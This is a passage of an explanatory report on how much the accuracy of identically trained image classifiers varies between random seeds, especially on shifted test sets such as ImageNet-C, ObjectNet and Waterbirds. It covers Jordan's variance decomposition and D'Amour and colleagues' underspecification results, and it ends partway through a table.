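# How much the accuracy of identically trained image models varies between random seeds on shifted test data

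## Training runs, random seeds and shifted test sets

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "golden retriever" or "tumour tissue". Most are neural networks, which are trained by automatically adjusting millions of internal numbers until the network labels a large collection of example images correctly. Training uses random numbers, so two runs with the same code, images and settings produce different classifiers. The two usually score almost the same on new images similar to the examples, but their scores can differ much more on images that are systematically different, such as drawings, blurred photographs or tissue scans from another hospital. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained one standard network 50 times. Its accuracy typically differed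 from the average by about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and by 2.4 points on heavily pixelated copies of them.

The size of this variation matters when ranking methods, since many published comparisons train each method only once. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) cites a measurement on CIFAR-10, a popular benchmark of small images, in which the accuracy of two training runs differed by 1.3 points by chance alone. For most of that benchmark's history, the two best methods were less than 1 point apart.

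### Where chance enters training

A network turns the pixel values of an image into one score per class, using many numbers called weights. At each training step, the computer runs a batch of labelled images through the network and computes a loss, a number that is large when the correct labels get low scores. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This method is called stochastic gradient descent. One pass through all the training images is called an epoch, and training usually takes many epochs.

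Training uses random numbers at three points. The program draws the network's starting weights at random. It also shuffles the training images, so each run uses them in a different order and in different batches. Finally, in a step called data augmentation, it alters images at random before use, for instance by cropping them or flipping them left to right, which gives the network more varied images than the collection contains.

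One starting number, the seed, normally determines all of these random numbers. In this report, a recipe is everything that determines how a model is trained except the seed: the architecture (the layout of the network's layers), the training images, the optimizer and its settings. A run is one complete training of a model with one recipe and one seed.

Researchers disagree about which source of randomness matters most. In Jordan's account of earlier work, two teams found that the starting weights influence a network's predictions more than the order of the images does, and a third team found the reverse. Summers and Dinneen changed a single bit in the starting weights, and the resulting networks disagreed with each other as much as networks trained from different seeds. Jordan reproduced the effect, though it depended on the length of training. Since such a small change can evidently have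 such a large effect, it is hard to attribute the differences between networks to any one source.

Some training methods, such as fine-tuning, involve less randomness. Fine-tuning starts from a network already trained on another, usually larger, dataset. Most of the starting weights are therefore the same in every run, and only the last part of the network starts from random values.

### Measuring the spread between runs

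Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on images that were not used in training but come from the same distribution as the training images, meaning the same sources and selection process. Shifted accuracy, also called out-of-distribution accuracy, is the share of correct answers on images that differ systematically from the training images. The figures below are invented and describe five runs of the same training recipe.

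| Run | Held-out accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 76.0 | 41.0 |
| B | 75.9 | 38.5 |
| C | 76.1 | 44.0 |
| D | 75.8 | 42.5 |
| E | 76.2 | 39.0 |
| Mean | 76.0 | 41.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.16 | 2.3 |
| Range | 0.4 | 5.5 |

The range is the best score minus the worst. The standard deviation measures how far a typical run lies from the mean. For k runs with accuracies a₁ to aₖ and mean ā, it is

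s = √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² / (k − 1) ).

Seed spread means the standard deviation of accuracy across runs, in percentage points. In the right-hand column, the five deviations from the mean are 0, −2.5, 3, 1.5 and −2. Their squares add up to 21.5. Dividing by four, one less than the number of runs, gives about 5.4, and the square root of that is 2.3. Run E has the best held-out accuracy of the five but the second-worst shifted accuracy, so choosing the run with the best held-out score would not have found the one that does best on the shifted data.

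A range is hard to compare across studies because it grows with the number of runs. Jordan trained a CIFAR-10 recipe 60,000 times and found a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a range of 1.4 points, more than nine times the standard deviation. In the invented table, which has five runs, the range is about two and a half times the standard deviation.

A test set is a finite sample, so a run may do well on it because it happens to contain more of the images that run classifies correctly. Jordan therefore separates accuracy on a particular test set from accuracy on the whole distribution it was drawn from. Test-set spread is the variation between seeds measured on that test set, and distribution-wise spread is the variation that would remain if the test set were infinitely large.

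### How the test sets came about

Most of the retraining experiments use ImageNet, which has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Its makers searched the photo site Flickr for each class and paid online workers to pick out the pictures that showed it. The usual test set is a separate validation set of 50,000 photographs. There are four kinds of shifted test sets.

| Kind of shift | Test set | Test images | Classes |
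|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | ImageNet-C | 50,000 photographs, each in 75 damaged versions | 1,000 |
| Rendition | ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 |
| Rendition | ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| New source | ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| New source | ObjectNet | 50,000 | 313, of which 113 are in ImageNet |
| New source | Camelyon17-WILDS | 85,054 | 2 |
| Subpopulation shift | Waterbirds | 5,794 | 2 |

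A corruption degrades an existing photograph without changing its subject. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruption algorithms to the ImageNet validation photographs. Three add noise like that caused by low light or faulty data transmission. Four blur the image, as poor focus, frosted glass, a moving camera or a rapid approach would. Four imitate snow, frost, fog and changing daylight. The remaining four alter contrast, stretch small regions, coarsen the pixels or apply JPEG compression. Each algorithm has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of each photograph. The paper also provides four extra corruptions, so some later papers count 19.

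A reported accuracy depends on the level of image damage, and papers test different levels. D'Amour and colleagues report accuracies at level five, the harshest, while *SwordBench* (2026) leaves that level out because the damage often hides the object completely.

ImageNet-R is a test set of renditions, which are drawings, toys, sculptures and other likenesses of an object. ImageNet contains few of them because its annotators were told to collect only photographs. To build ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, searched Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", had online workers discard the mismatches, and then had graduate students check the remaining images. A ResNet-50, the standard network in this literature, misclassified 63.9% of the renditions, compared with 7.9% of ordinary photographs from the same 200 classes.

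Wang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, assembled ImageNet-Sketch from black-and-white results of Google image searches for "sketch of" each class name. The set has 50 images per class. Where too few good sketches remained, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50, so the set has somewhat fewer independent images than its size suggests. Its images are also similar in kind to those in ImageNet-R, and *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) treats sketches as a subset of renditions. Results that agree across these two sets are therefore weaker evidence than results that agree across unrelated shifts.

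Some shifted test sets contain real images of the same classes, collected by other people or in other places. The mildest case is ImageNet-V2. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's own procedure as closely as they could, with the same website, photographs from a similar period and the same instructions to workers, and took ten new images per class. Even so, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. They made three versions, which differ in the share of workers who picked each image. Compared with the original validation set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version closest to ImageNet in this share, and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most often picked images. With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for one model's accuracy is at most about ±1 point, so random sampling cannot explain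 the 11.8-point drop.

ObjectNet departs further from ImageNet. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, with the background, rotation and camera angle set at random, so a chair may lie on its side on a bed. On the 113 classes that the two datasets share, networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

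The medical example, Camelyon17-WILDS, comes from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a suite of ten datasets with realistic shifts. It consists of patches, 96 pixels square, from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the classifier must decide whether the centre of each patch contains tumour. Three Dutch hospitals supply 302,436 training patches and another 33,560 held-out ones. A fourth hospital supplies 34,904 patches for choosing settings, and a fifth supplies the 85,054 patches in the shifted test set. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth hospital for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive. Hospitals stain tissue differently, which is probably the main visible difference between their patches. The test patches come from only ten slides, so they provide far less evidence than 85,054 independent patches would.

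In a subpopulation shift, the test images belong to groups that were present in training, but in other proportions. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set 95% of the birds of each type appear on their usual background, so the background alone is a good guide to the answer. In the test set each type appears equally often on both. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the counts:

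| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

The usual score here is worst-group accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. When Sagawa and colleagues also report an average, they weight each group by its share of the training images, so that the average represents held-out accuracy. Waterbirds on land then count for about 1.2% of the average, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and lose little more than a percentage point of average accuracy. With standard training, their network reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

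### Shared failures and underspecification

A low score on shifted images can arise in two ways. One makes runs differ, while the other, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure, should affect every run alike. Their example is a classifier of skin lesions. Doctors had drawn surgical ink around lesions that they judged cancerous, so ink was a useful sign of cancer in the training photographs. A classifier that did not use the ink would have scored worse on held-out photographs from the same clinics. Training therefore favors relying on the ink in every run, and accuracy should fall similarly across runs where the ink is missing.

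Underspecification is a matter of ties. Let P be the distribution of the training images, and let

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

be the expected loss ℓ of a classifier f on images X with labels Y from P. Training looks for a classifier with low R, and a held-out test checks nothing else. A recipe is underspecified, in the definition of D'Amour and colleagues, if it could return many classifiers with similarly low R. That would be harmless if they all behaved alike on other distributions too. The word matters here for the case in which they do not. Nothing in the recipe then favours the classifiers that cope well with the shift, and something as arbitrary as the seed can decide which one comes out.

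Their simplest example is a textbook model of an epidemic, in which infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate this difference, but little else. If it is 0.3 per day, β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both fit the early data. Yet the first pair implies that about 23% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 40%. Which pair a fitting program settles on depends on where its search begins.

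In the invented table of five runs, the mean accuracy falls from 76 to 41, a drop the runs share, while the standard deviation of 2.3 measures how much they vary with the seed. Real test sets can show both a shared drop and variation between seeds. The size of the drop therefore does not, by itself, indicate underspecification or rule it out.

To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues run the same training recipe with different seeds. They check whether the spread in scores on the shifted test is large relative to the spread on the held-out test or some external reference, whether held-out scores fail to predict shifted scores, and whether the runs differ systematically and not just through sampling noise. Changing the seed produces only some of the classifiers that a recipe could return, so this method can reveal underspecification, but a small spread between seeds does not prove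 that a recipe is free of it.

Seed variation raises three questions for anyone reading an accuracy figure on shifted images. How many percentage points of difference can the seed alone explain, after allowing for sampling noise? How does that compare with the gap between architectures? What can a comparison prove if it uses only one run of each training recipe?

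## How much of the spread on a test set is sampling noise

Jordan argued that almost all of the spread in accuracy on held-out images is sampling noise. Jordan was replying to Picard (2021), who had used far fewer runs and, in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, took the gaps between runs of one recipe as evidence that some seeds are better than others.

### Picard's seed scans

Picard trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, at about 30 seconds per run. The mean accuracy was 90.02% and the standard deviation 0.23 points, but the best run scored 1.82 points higher than the worst. Picard then trained 500 seeds for twice as long to test whether stopping too early had caused the spread. Accuracy and its spread both levelled off after about 25 epochs, with the standard deviation still at 0.20 points and the range at 1.27 points.

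Training ImageNet networks from scratch would have cost too much, so Picard fine-tuned three pretrained ones, with 50 seeds each.

| Network | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Worst run | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pretrained with labels | 75.48 | 0.10 | 75.25 | 75.69 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained without labels | 75.15 | 0.08 | 74.98 | 75.35 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained without labels | 76.83 | 0.11 | 76.63 | 77.09 |

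The best and worst runs differ by 0.37 to 0.46 points. Picard rounds this to 0.5 and says that researchers treat a difference of that size on ImageNet as significant, even as an argument for publication at very selective venues. The major computer vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, and many authors try small variants of a method before they submit, which has much the same effect as trying many seeds, even if no one searches for a good seed on purpose.

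But the gap between the best and worst of many runs overstates how much a typical pair differs. If accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10 points, fewer than one in 2,000 random pairs of runs differ by at least 0.5 points. With a standard deviation of 0.20, as in the longer CIFAR-10 runs, about one in 13 pairs do. Picard notes that the CIFAR-10 networks were well below the best accuracy of the time, and that better ones may vary less. He also notes that the ImageNet runs all started from the same pretrained weights, so accuracy may vary more when networks are trained from scratch.

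Because the spread persisted after convergence, Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. The scans cannot establish this because they used a single test set for all the runs. Equally good models that miss different images would produce the same persistent spread.

### Whether lucky runs stay lucky

A second test set can separate the two explanations, since a better model should do well on both sets. Jordan trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 and 64 epochs, with 60,000 runs of each length. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves and checked whether the runs that did well on one half also did well on the other.

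After short training, runs that scored higher on the first half of the test set also tended to score higher on the second. After 64 epochs this relation had almost vanished, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second. The top quarter of runs on the first half, which must have been roughly a quarter of a point above the mean there, beat the mean on the second half by only 0.02 points. Retraining this recipe many times and keeping the best run would give a test score above 95%, against a mean of 94.42%, but almost no gain on new images.

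Jordan next tested whether errors on different images are independent, meaning that knowing a run missed one image does not help predict whether it missed another. For one pair of images, 36.2% of the runs classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. Under independence, 0.362 × 0.607 = 22.0% of runs should get both right, and 21.8% did. Of the nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed from their predicted value by more than two percentage points.

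If errors are independent, each image behaves like a biased coin that every run tosses once. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that miss image i. The variance of that toss is εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), and the variance of the error rate on n images is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

For the 64-epoch runs, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. For the 4-epoch runs, it predicts 0.22 points, but he observed 0.56. Sampling noise therefore accounts for nearly all of the spread after full training, but only a small part of it when training stops early.

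Sampling noise adds to the spread between runs only if the test set is finite and the runs disagree about individual images. Jordan trained a simple linear classifier, whose training always ends at the same solution, on the same data. The standard deviation of its accuracy across runs was below 0.01 points, although the test set was no larger.

The usual binomial variance, p(1 − p)/n for a model with accuracy p on n test images, overstates the noise between runs. It implies a standard deviation of 0.23 points for the 64-epoch runs, but it describes how one model's score would vary over many fresh test sets. When all runs share one test set, the images that every run gets right add nothing to the differences between them. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) reports the same effect in 25 language models that judge whether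 a sentence is positive or negative. All 25 were right on the same 82% of sentences, and the binomial variance was 3.6 times the variance observed between runs.

### Splitting the variance in two

Jordan's argument rests on a formula that splits test-set variance into one part from the models and another from the sample of images. Let eᵢ be 1 if a run misclassifies image i and 0 otherwise. The run's error rate on n images is the average of e₁ to eₙ. Accuracy is one minus the error rate, so both have the same variance.

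The derivation uses the covariance of two images' errors, Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ). It is positive if runs that miss one image tend to miss the other, and zero if the errors are independent. The variance of an average is the sum of the covariances of all pairs, divided by n²:

Var(test error) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ).

In n of these terms i and j are the same image, and the covariance is simply that image's variance, Var(eᵢ). The other n(n − 1) terms involve two different images. Now average over all the test sets that someone could have drawn from the same distribution. Write V for the average variance of a single image and C for the average covariance of two images drawn independently. Then

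expected test-set variance = V/n + (1 − 1/n) C.

It remains to show that C is the distribution-wise variance, the square of the distribution-wise spread. Take one run, and for each image x let dₓ be its error minus the average error of all runs on that image. The amount by which this run's true error rate exceeds the average run's is the mean of dₓ over all images. The square of a mean equals the mean of the products dₓ·d_y over all pairs of images. Averaging both sides over runs turns the left side into the variance of the true error rate, σ², and the right side into the average covariance, C. Hence C = σ², and

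expected test-set variance = (1 − 1/n) σ² + V/n.

So runs differ in true accuracy only to the extent that errors within a run are correlated across images. If a run that misses a sketch of a dog is also more likely to miss a sketch of a lighthouse, some runs will have lower true accuracy than others. Differences caused by independent errors average out over many images. As the test set grows, the V/n term shrinks and the σ² term stays the same.

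Rearranging gives an estimate of σ² from a single test set:

σ̂² = n/(n − 1) × [ test-set variance − (1/n²) Σ Var(eᵢ) ].

The subtracted term is the variance that independent errors would produce. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many test sets is the true σ². For the 64-epoch runs, the rounded figures give √(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.034 points. Jordan's unrounded figures give a distribution-wise spread of 0.033 points, so about 5% of the test-set variance reflects real differences between models. For the 4-epoch runs, the same calculation gives 0.52 points, which is most of the observed 0.56.

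The subtraction is needed because training runs can have correlated errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same distinction for language models. When a fixed model answers each question with its own random draw, the variance of the total score is the sum of the variances of the questions. This is not necessarily true when the training seed varies, since one seed affects every answer. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, uses a similar but older decomposition from educational testing. It separates differences between seeds, differences in difficulty between maps, and the tendency of particular seeds to do well on particular maps.

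### A worked example

In this invented table, four runs classify five images, and a 1 marks an error.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Run B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Run C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Run D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.067 |

All variances use the divisor k − 1, which is 3 here. The error rates have a variance of 0.067, which is a test-set spread of 26 points. The variances for the five images add up to 0.833, and dividing by n² = 25 gives 0.033, the part that would come from independent errors. Multiplying the remaining 0.033 by 5/4 gives σ̂² = 0.042, a distribution-wise spread of about 20 points.

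Now suppose that run A, rather than run D, had missed image 2. Each image still has the same variance, but the error rates become 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. Their variance falls to 0.013, and the estimate falls to −0.025. An unbiased estimate of a small variance is sometimes negative, even though the true variance cannot be, and the sensible reading is that the data show no real difference between the runs.

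The variance estimate is also imprecise when there are few runs. If accuracies are normally distributed, the standard error of a variance estimated from k runs is about √(2/(k − 1)) times the variance, which is 20% for 50 runs, 4.5% for 1,000 and 0.6% for 60,000. Jordan needed tens of thousands of runs to measure real differences that made up 5% of the total variance. Picard's 50 runs could not have detected them. Where real differences make up most of the variance, a few dozen runs can be enough.

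Jordan did not reanalyse Picard's networks, but the two studies can be roughly compared. If noise had the same relation to the error rate in both, it would account for about 0.19 of the 0.20 points of spread in Picard's longer CIFAR-10 runs, and about 0.19 of the 0.23 points in the shorter ones. The shorter runs could therefore have a real spread of roughly 0.12 points.

### Predicting the noise from the error rate

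Jordan also explains why fully trained networks have any test-set spread at all. The explanation starts from class-wise calibration, a regularity that *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reported. If a training recipe is calibrated in this sense, then among the images that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% are cats, and the same holds for every class and every percentage. If all runs of a calibrated recipe agreed on every image, they could make no errors, because every image they all labeled "cat" would have to be a cat. A calibrated recipe that makes mistakes must therefore produce runs that disagree.

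For two classes, this leads to an exact formula. Suppose 30% of runs label each image in some group "tumour", and 30% of the group are tumours. On a tumour image 70% of runs are wrong, and on any other image 30% are. The variance of the error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in both cases. The average error rate in the group is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, exactly twice the variance. The same doubling holds for any percentage, so V is half the average error rate, and

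expected test-set variance = error/(2n) + (1 − 1/n) σ².

If σ² is negligible, the error rate of a single run is enough to estimate the spread. With a 10% error rate on 10,000 images, the estimated variance is 0.1/(2 × 10,000) = 0.000005, a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points. The binomial formula would give 0.30 points. Jordan tested this estimate on 511 two-class tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way. It accounted for 99.6% of the variation in spread between tasks.

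With more than two classes, calibration gives only a lower bound on the expected variance, which is error/(nk) for k classes and n test images. On CIFAR-10 this bound corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.075 points, half the observed 0.149. For Picard's ImageNet networks, with 1,000 classes, it corresponds to about 0.007 points, which is less than a tenth of what Picard measured and too low to be useful.

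The two-class formula also fails when the runs are not calibrated. If they share too many of their mistakes, V is less than half the error rate and the formula overstates the noise. If runs are calibrated, two of them should disagree on as many images as one gets wrong. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* tested this with networks trained on only 10,000 images from 100 classes. Runs that differed only in their starting weights were wrong on 68% of test images but disagreed on 59%. Runs trained on different images disagreed on about 70%.

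In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) found that calibration gets worse as runs disagree more and does not carry over reliably to shifted data. Checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels, and with labels and several runs, Jordan's estimator can be computed directly. The shortcut also assumes that σ² is negligible, which is what needs to be determined on shifted images.

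### A test for a few dozen runs

Few research groups can train thousands of networks. D'Amour and colleagues had 50 runs of one recipe and 30 of another, so they used a permutation test to check whether the observed spread was larger than chance would produce if no run were better than any other.

If all runs are equally good, each error on an image was equally likely to come from any of them. One can therefore randomly reassign the errors on each image among the runs, keeping the number of runs that missed it fixed, and compute the spread of the resulting accuracies. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffles with a spread at least as large as the real one. In the worked example above, 24 of the 96 ways to distribute the errors give a spread as large as the one in the table, so the p-value is 0.25. Although the estimated spread was 20 points, four runs and five images are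 too few to rule out chance.

For the 50 runs of ResNet-50, D'Amour and colleagues obtained p = 0.203 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and p = 0.002 on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions. For 30 runs of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger image collection, the values were 0.474 and 0.000. The results on ordinary photographs gave no sign of real differences between runs, in line with Jordan's result, while those on ObjectNet gave strong evidence of them. A high p-value does not prove that the runs are equal, since 50 runs would miss a difference as small as the one Jordan measured. The p-value also does not measure the size of the differences, so the estimator is needed for that.

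A small group of test images has more sampling noise than the full test set, so its accuracy varies more between runs even if nothing is special about the group. The variation should therefore be compared with that of random groups of the same size. In a study of skin photographs, D'Amour and colleagues created such groups by shuffling the skin-type labels across test images. Accuracy on one of the four skin types varied more between runs than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03). Across four independent tests, at least one p-value that low would occur by chance about one time in nine, and the team calls the result exploratory.

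Both the estimator and the permutation test treat the images as independent draws. This assumption is doubtful for Camelyon17-WILDS, whose test patches come from only ten slides. A run that handles one slide's stain poorly will misclassify many of that slide's patches. Both methods would count the resulting errors as a real difference between runs, even if the difference would average out over a hundred slides. The permutation test can still show that runs differ on these ten slides, but it supports a weaker conclusion about the hospital as a whole.

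### Unstable training and shifted images

Jordan's paper reports two exceptions to its result. One is unstable or unfinished training. Doubling the best learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, raised the test-set spread on CIFAR-10 only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated distribution-wise variance rose fivefold. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise sentences with the same meaning. The larger model's test-set spread was about three times the smaller's (2.24 points against 0.80), but its distribution-wise spread was ten times as large (2.08 against 0.21). Keeping the best of many runs would therefore be worthwhile for the larger model but nearly useless for the smaller.

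Later work suggests that convergence matters more than training length. In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), Jordan applied the estimator to six versions of a very fast recipe, with 10,000 runs of each. None trained for more than 20 epochs, yet the distribution-wise spread was only 0.018 to 0.037 points, compared with a test-set spread of 0.116 to 0.157. The earlier recipe needed 64 epochs to become that stable. Averaging each network's predictions over several altered copies of a test image lowered the test-set spread but made the runs less well calibrated, as the theory predicts.

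The 1,000 runs of a small CIFAR-10 network analysed by Knopov and Shvai are at the opposite extreme. The mean accuracy was only 48.7%, and the standard deviation was 1.36 points. Sampling noise accounts for at most 14% of the variance, based on the binomial formula, which overstates the noise. Without that noise, the standard deviation would still be at least 1.26 points. A minority of seeds ended in much worse solutions, the worst 8 points below the median, so a handful of runs could easily miss them.

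A seed's advantage evidently can carry over from one set of test data to another when the score is something other than ordinary accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) repeated the check with two sets of test data for certified robustness, the share of images for which software can prove that no tiny change to the pixels would alter the network's answer. Across ten seeds, the standard deviation was 28.8 points. The correlation between the seeds' scores on the two sets was 0.96 in one case and 0.46 in another, compared with 0.03 for Jordan's accuracies, though ten seeds give only a rough estimate.

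The other exception is shifted data. In Jordan's 1,000 ImageNet runs, the distribution-wise variance on each of three shifted test sets was at least six times that on ImageNet-V2, which closely imitates the original test set. The first version of the paper, *Calibrated Chaos* (Jordan, 2023), had the subtitle "Variance Between Runs of Neural Network Training is Harmless and Inevitable", but in it Jordan described the results on shifted images as a caveat to the title. The title of the published version omits "harmless".

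## Retraining experiments on ImageNet: corruptions, renditions and unusual object photographs

The main measurements of how much accuracy varies between seeds on shifted ImageNet test sets come from two studies of convolutional networks. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) compared 50 runs of one network and 30 of another, and Jordan (2023) compared 1,000 runs. Their results agree fairly well on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in odd positions, where accuracy typically differs by a few tenths of a percentage point between runs. On some severely damaged photographs, which only D'Amour and colleagues tested, it differs by whole percentage points.

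### Fifty ResNet-50s and thirty BiT networks

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s from scratch on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also tested BiT (Big Transfer), a much larger relative of ResNet-50 that was among the most accurate image classifiers of its time. BiT's developers had pretrained it on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times, starting from the same pretrained weights each time. The table gives mean accuracies in percent and seed spreads in percentage points. The corruptions are at level five, the most severe.

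| Test set | ResNet-50 mean | ResNet-50 spread | BiT mean | BiT spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 runs varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen runs differ by 2.7 points on average, and the best and worst of 50 differ by about 11. A single training run could easily have scored either 16% or 24% on the pixelated photographs, with no sign of the difference in its accuracy on ordinary ones.

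A larger drop in accuracy does not always come with a larger spread between runs. ResNet-50's runs differ by less than a point on reduced contrast and on motion blur, although both corruptions lower its accuracy more than pixelation does. For BiT, reduced contrast produces the largest spread and pixelation a much smaller one. These differences are too large to be explained by the small number of runs, since the standard error of a standard deviation is about 10% of its value with 50 runs and about 13% with 30. The spread measured for one recipe on one corruption is therefore a poor predictor of the spread for another recipe.

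Some of the spread in the BiT results may come from the training recipe rather than the seed, because the runs initialized the newly added weights in three different ways. Ten runs set these weights to zero, ten drew them from a uniform distribution, and ten drew them from a normal distribution. All thirty runs started from the same pretrained weights. Repeating the pretraining with new seeds could have produced a larger spread, but the experiment did not test this.

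D'Amour and colleagues found it notable that the variation persisted in BiT, since larger models trained on more data are usually more robust to shifts. They suggest that as models grow, these differences may make up a larger share of the improvement still possible. Two recipes are too few to test that idea, and the spread was smaller for BiT than for ResNet-50 on pixelation and brightness but larger on contrast and ObjectNet.

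The paper tabulates only four of the 15 corruptions. The spread can reach 2.4 points, as it does on pixelation, but the typical spread over all 15 may well be lower.

### How much noise 50,000 photographs can add

ImageNet-C applies each corruption to the same 50,000 photographs as the ordinary test, so an unlucky choice of photographs cannot explain why the spread rises from 0.1 to 2.4 points. The sampling noise on this many images still needs to be checked to confirm it is small enough.

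For a given mean accuracy p, the noise variance is largest when all images are equally hard, and it then equals the binomial variance p(1 − p)/n. For ResNet-50 on pixelated photographs, the largest possible noise is

√(0.197 × 0.803 / 50,000) ≈ 0.0018,

or 0.18 points. Subtracting it from the observed spread leaves √(2.4² − 0.18²) ≈ 2.39 points. Even if every photograph were a fair coin toss, the noise would be only 0.22 points. At least 99% of the variance on pixelated photographs therefore reflects real differences between the runs.

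A very weak dependence between errors is enough to cause this. The distribution-wise variance equals the average covariance between the errors on two images, which is 0.024² ≈ 0.00057 here. The variance of a single image's error is at most 0.197 × 0.803 ≈ 0.158, so the correlation is about 0.004 if all images are equally hard, and somewhat higher if they are not. This correlation is too small to notice in a single pair of images, but its effect does not average out over 50,000 images.

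The same bound is less conclusive for brightness, where the noise could be as large as 0.22 points and the observed spread is 0.3 points, so noise could account for up to about half of the observed variance. For contrast and motion blur, the bound is about 0.13 points, far below the observed spreads of 0.8 and 0.7 points.

### Two runs with the same score can disagree on half the images

Two runs can have the same accuracy but classify different images correctly. D'Amour and colleagues also measured how often two runs of the same training recipe gave different labels to the same image.

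| Network | All ImageNet classes | ImageNet classes shared with ObjectNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.0% | 24.5% | 50.9% |
| BiT | 6.4% | 9.4% | 25.3% |

The middle column gives the fairer comparison. Even on ordinary photographs, the runs disagree more often on the 113 shared classes, so part of the rise from 16.0% to 50.9% comes from the choice of classes. Within the shared classes, disagreement roughly doubles for ResNet-50 and nearly triples for BiT.

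Two ResNet-50s may thus have ObjectNet accuracies within a few tenths of a point of each other and still label half the photographs differently. In some of these disagreements, both runs are wrong. In the rest, only one run is right, but each run is right about equally often, so their accuracies stay close. The disagreement rate is therefore more relevant than the spread in accuracy to someone who wants to know how a network will label a particular photograph.

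The permutation test gave strong evidence of real differences between runs of each network on ObjectNet (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50), so the cancellation is incomplete there.

### A thousand ResNet-18s

Jordan trained ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family, 1,000 times on ImageNet. Each run lasted 100 epochs, and mean validation accuracy was 71.0%. Jordan then estimated the distribution-wise spread on five test sets. The last two columns show the gaps between runs that these spreads imply, assuming true accuracies follow a bell curve.

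| Test set | Distribution-wise spread | Average gap between two runs | Expected gap between best and worst of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
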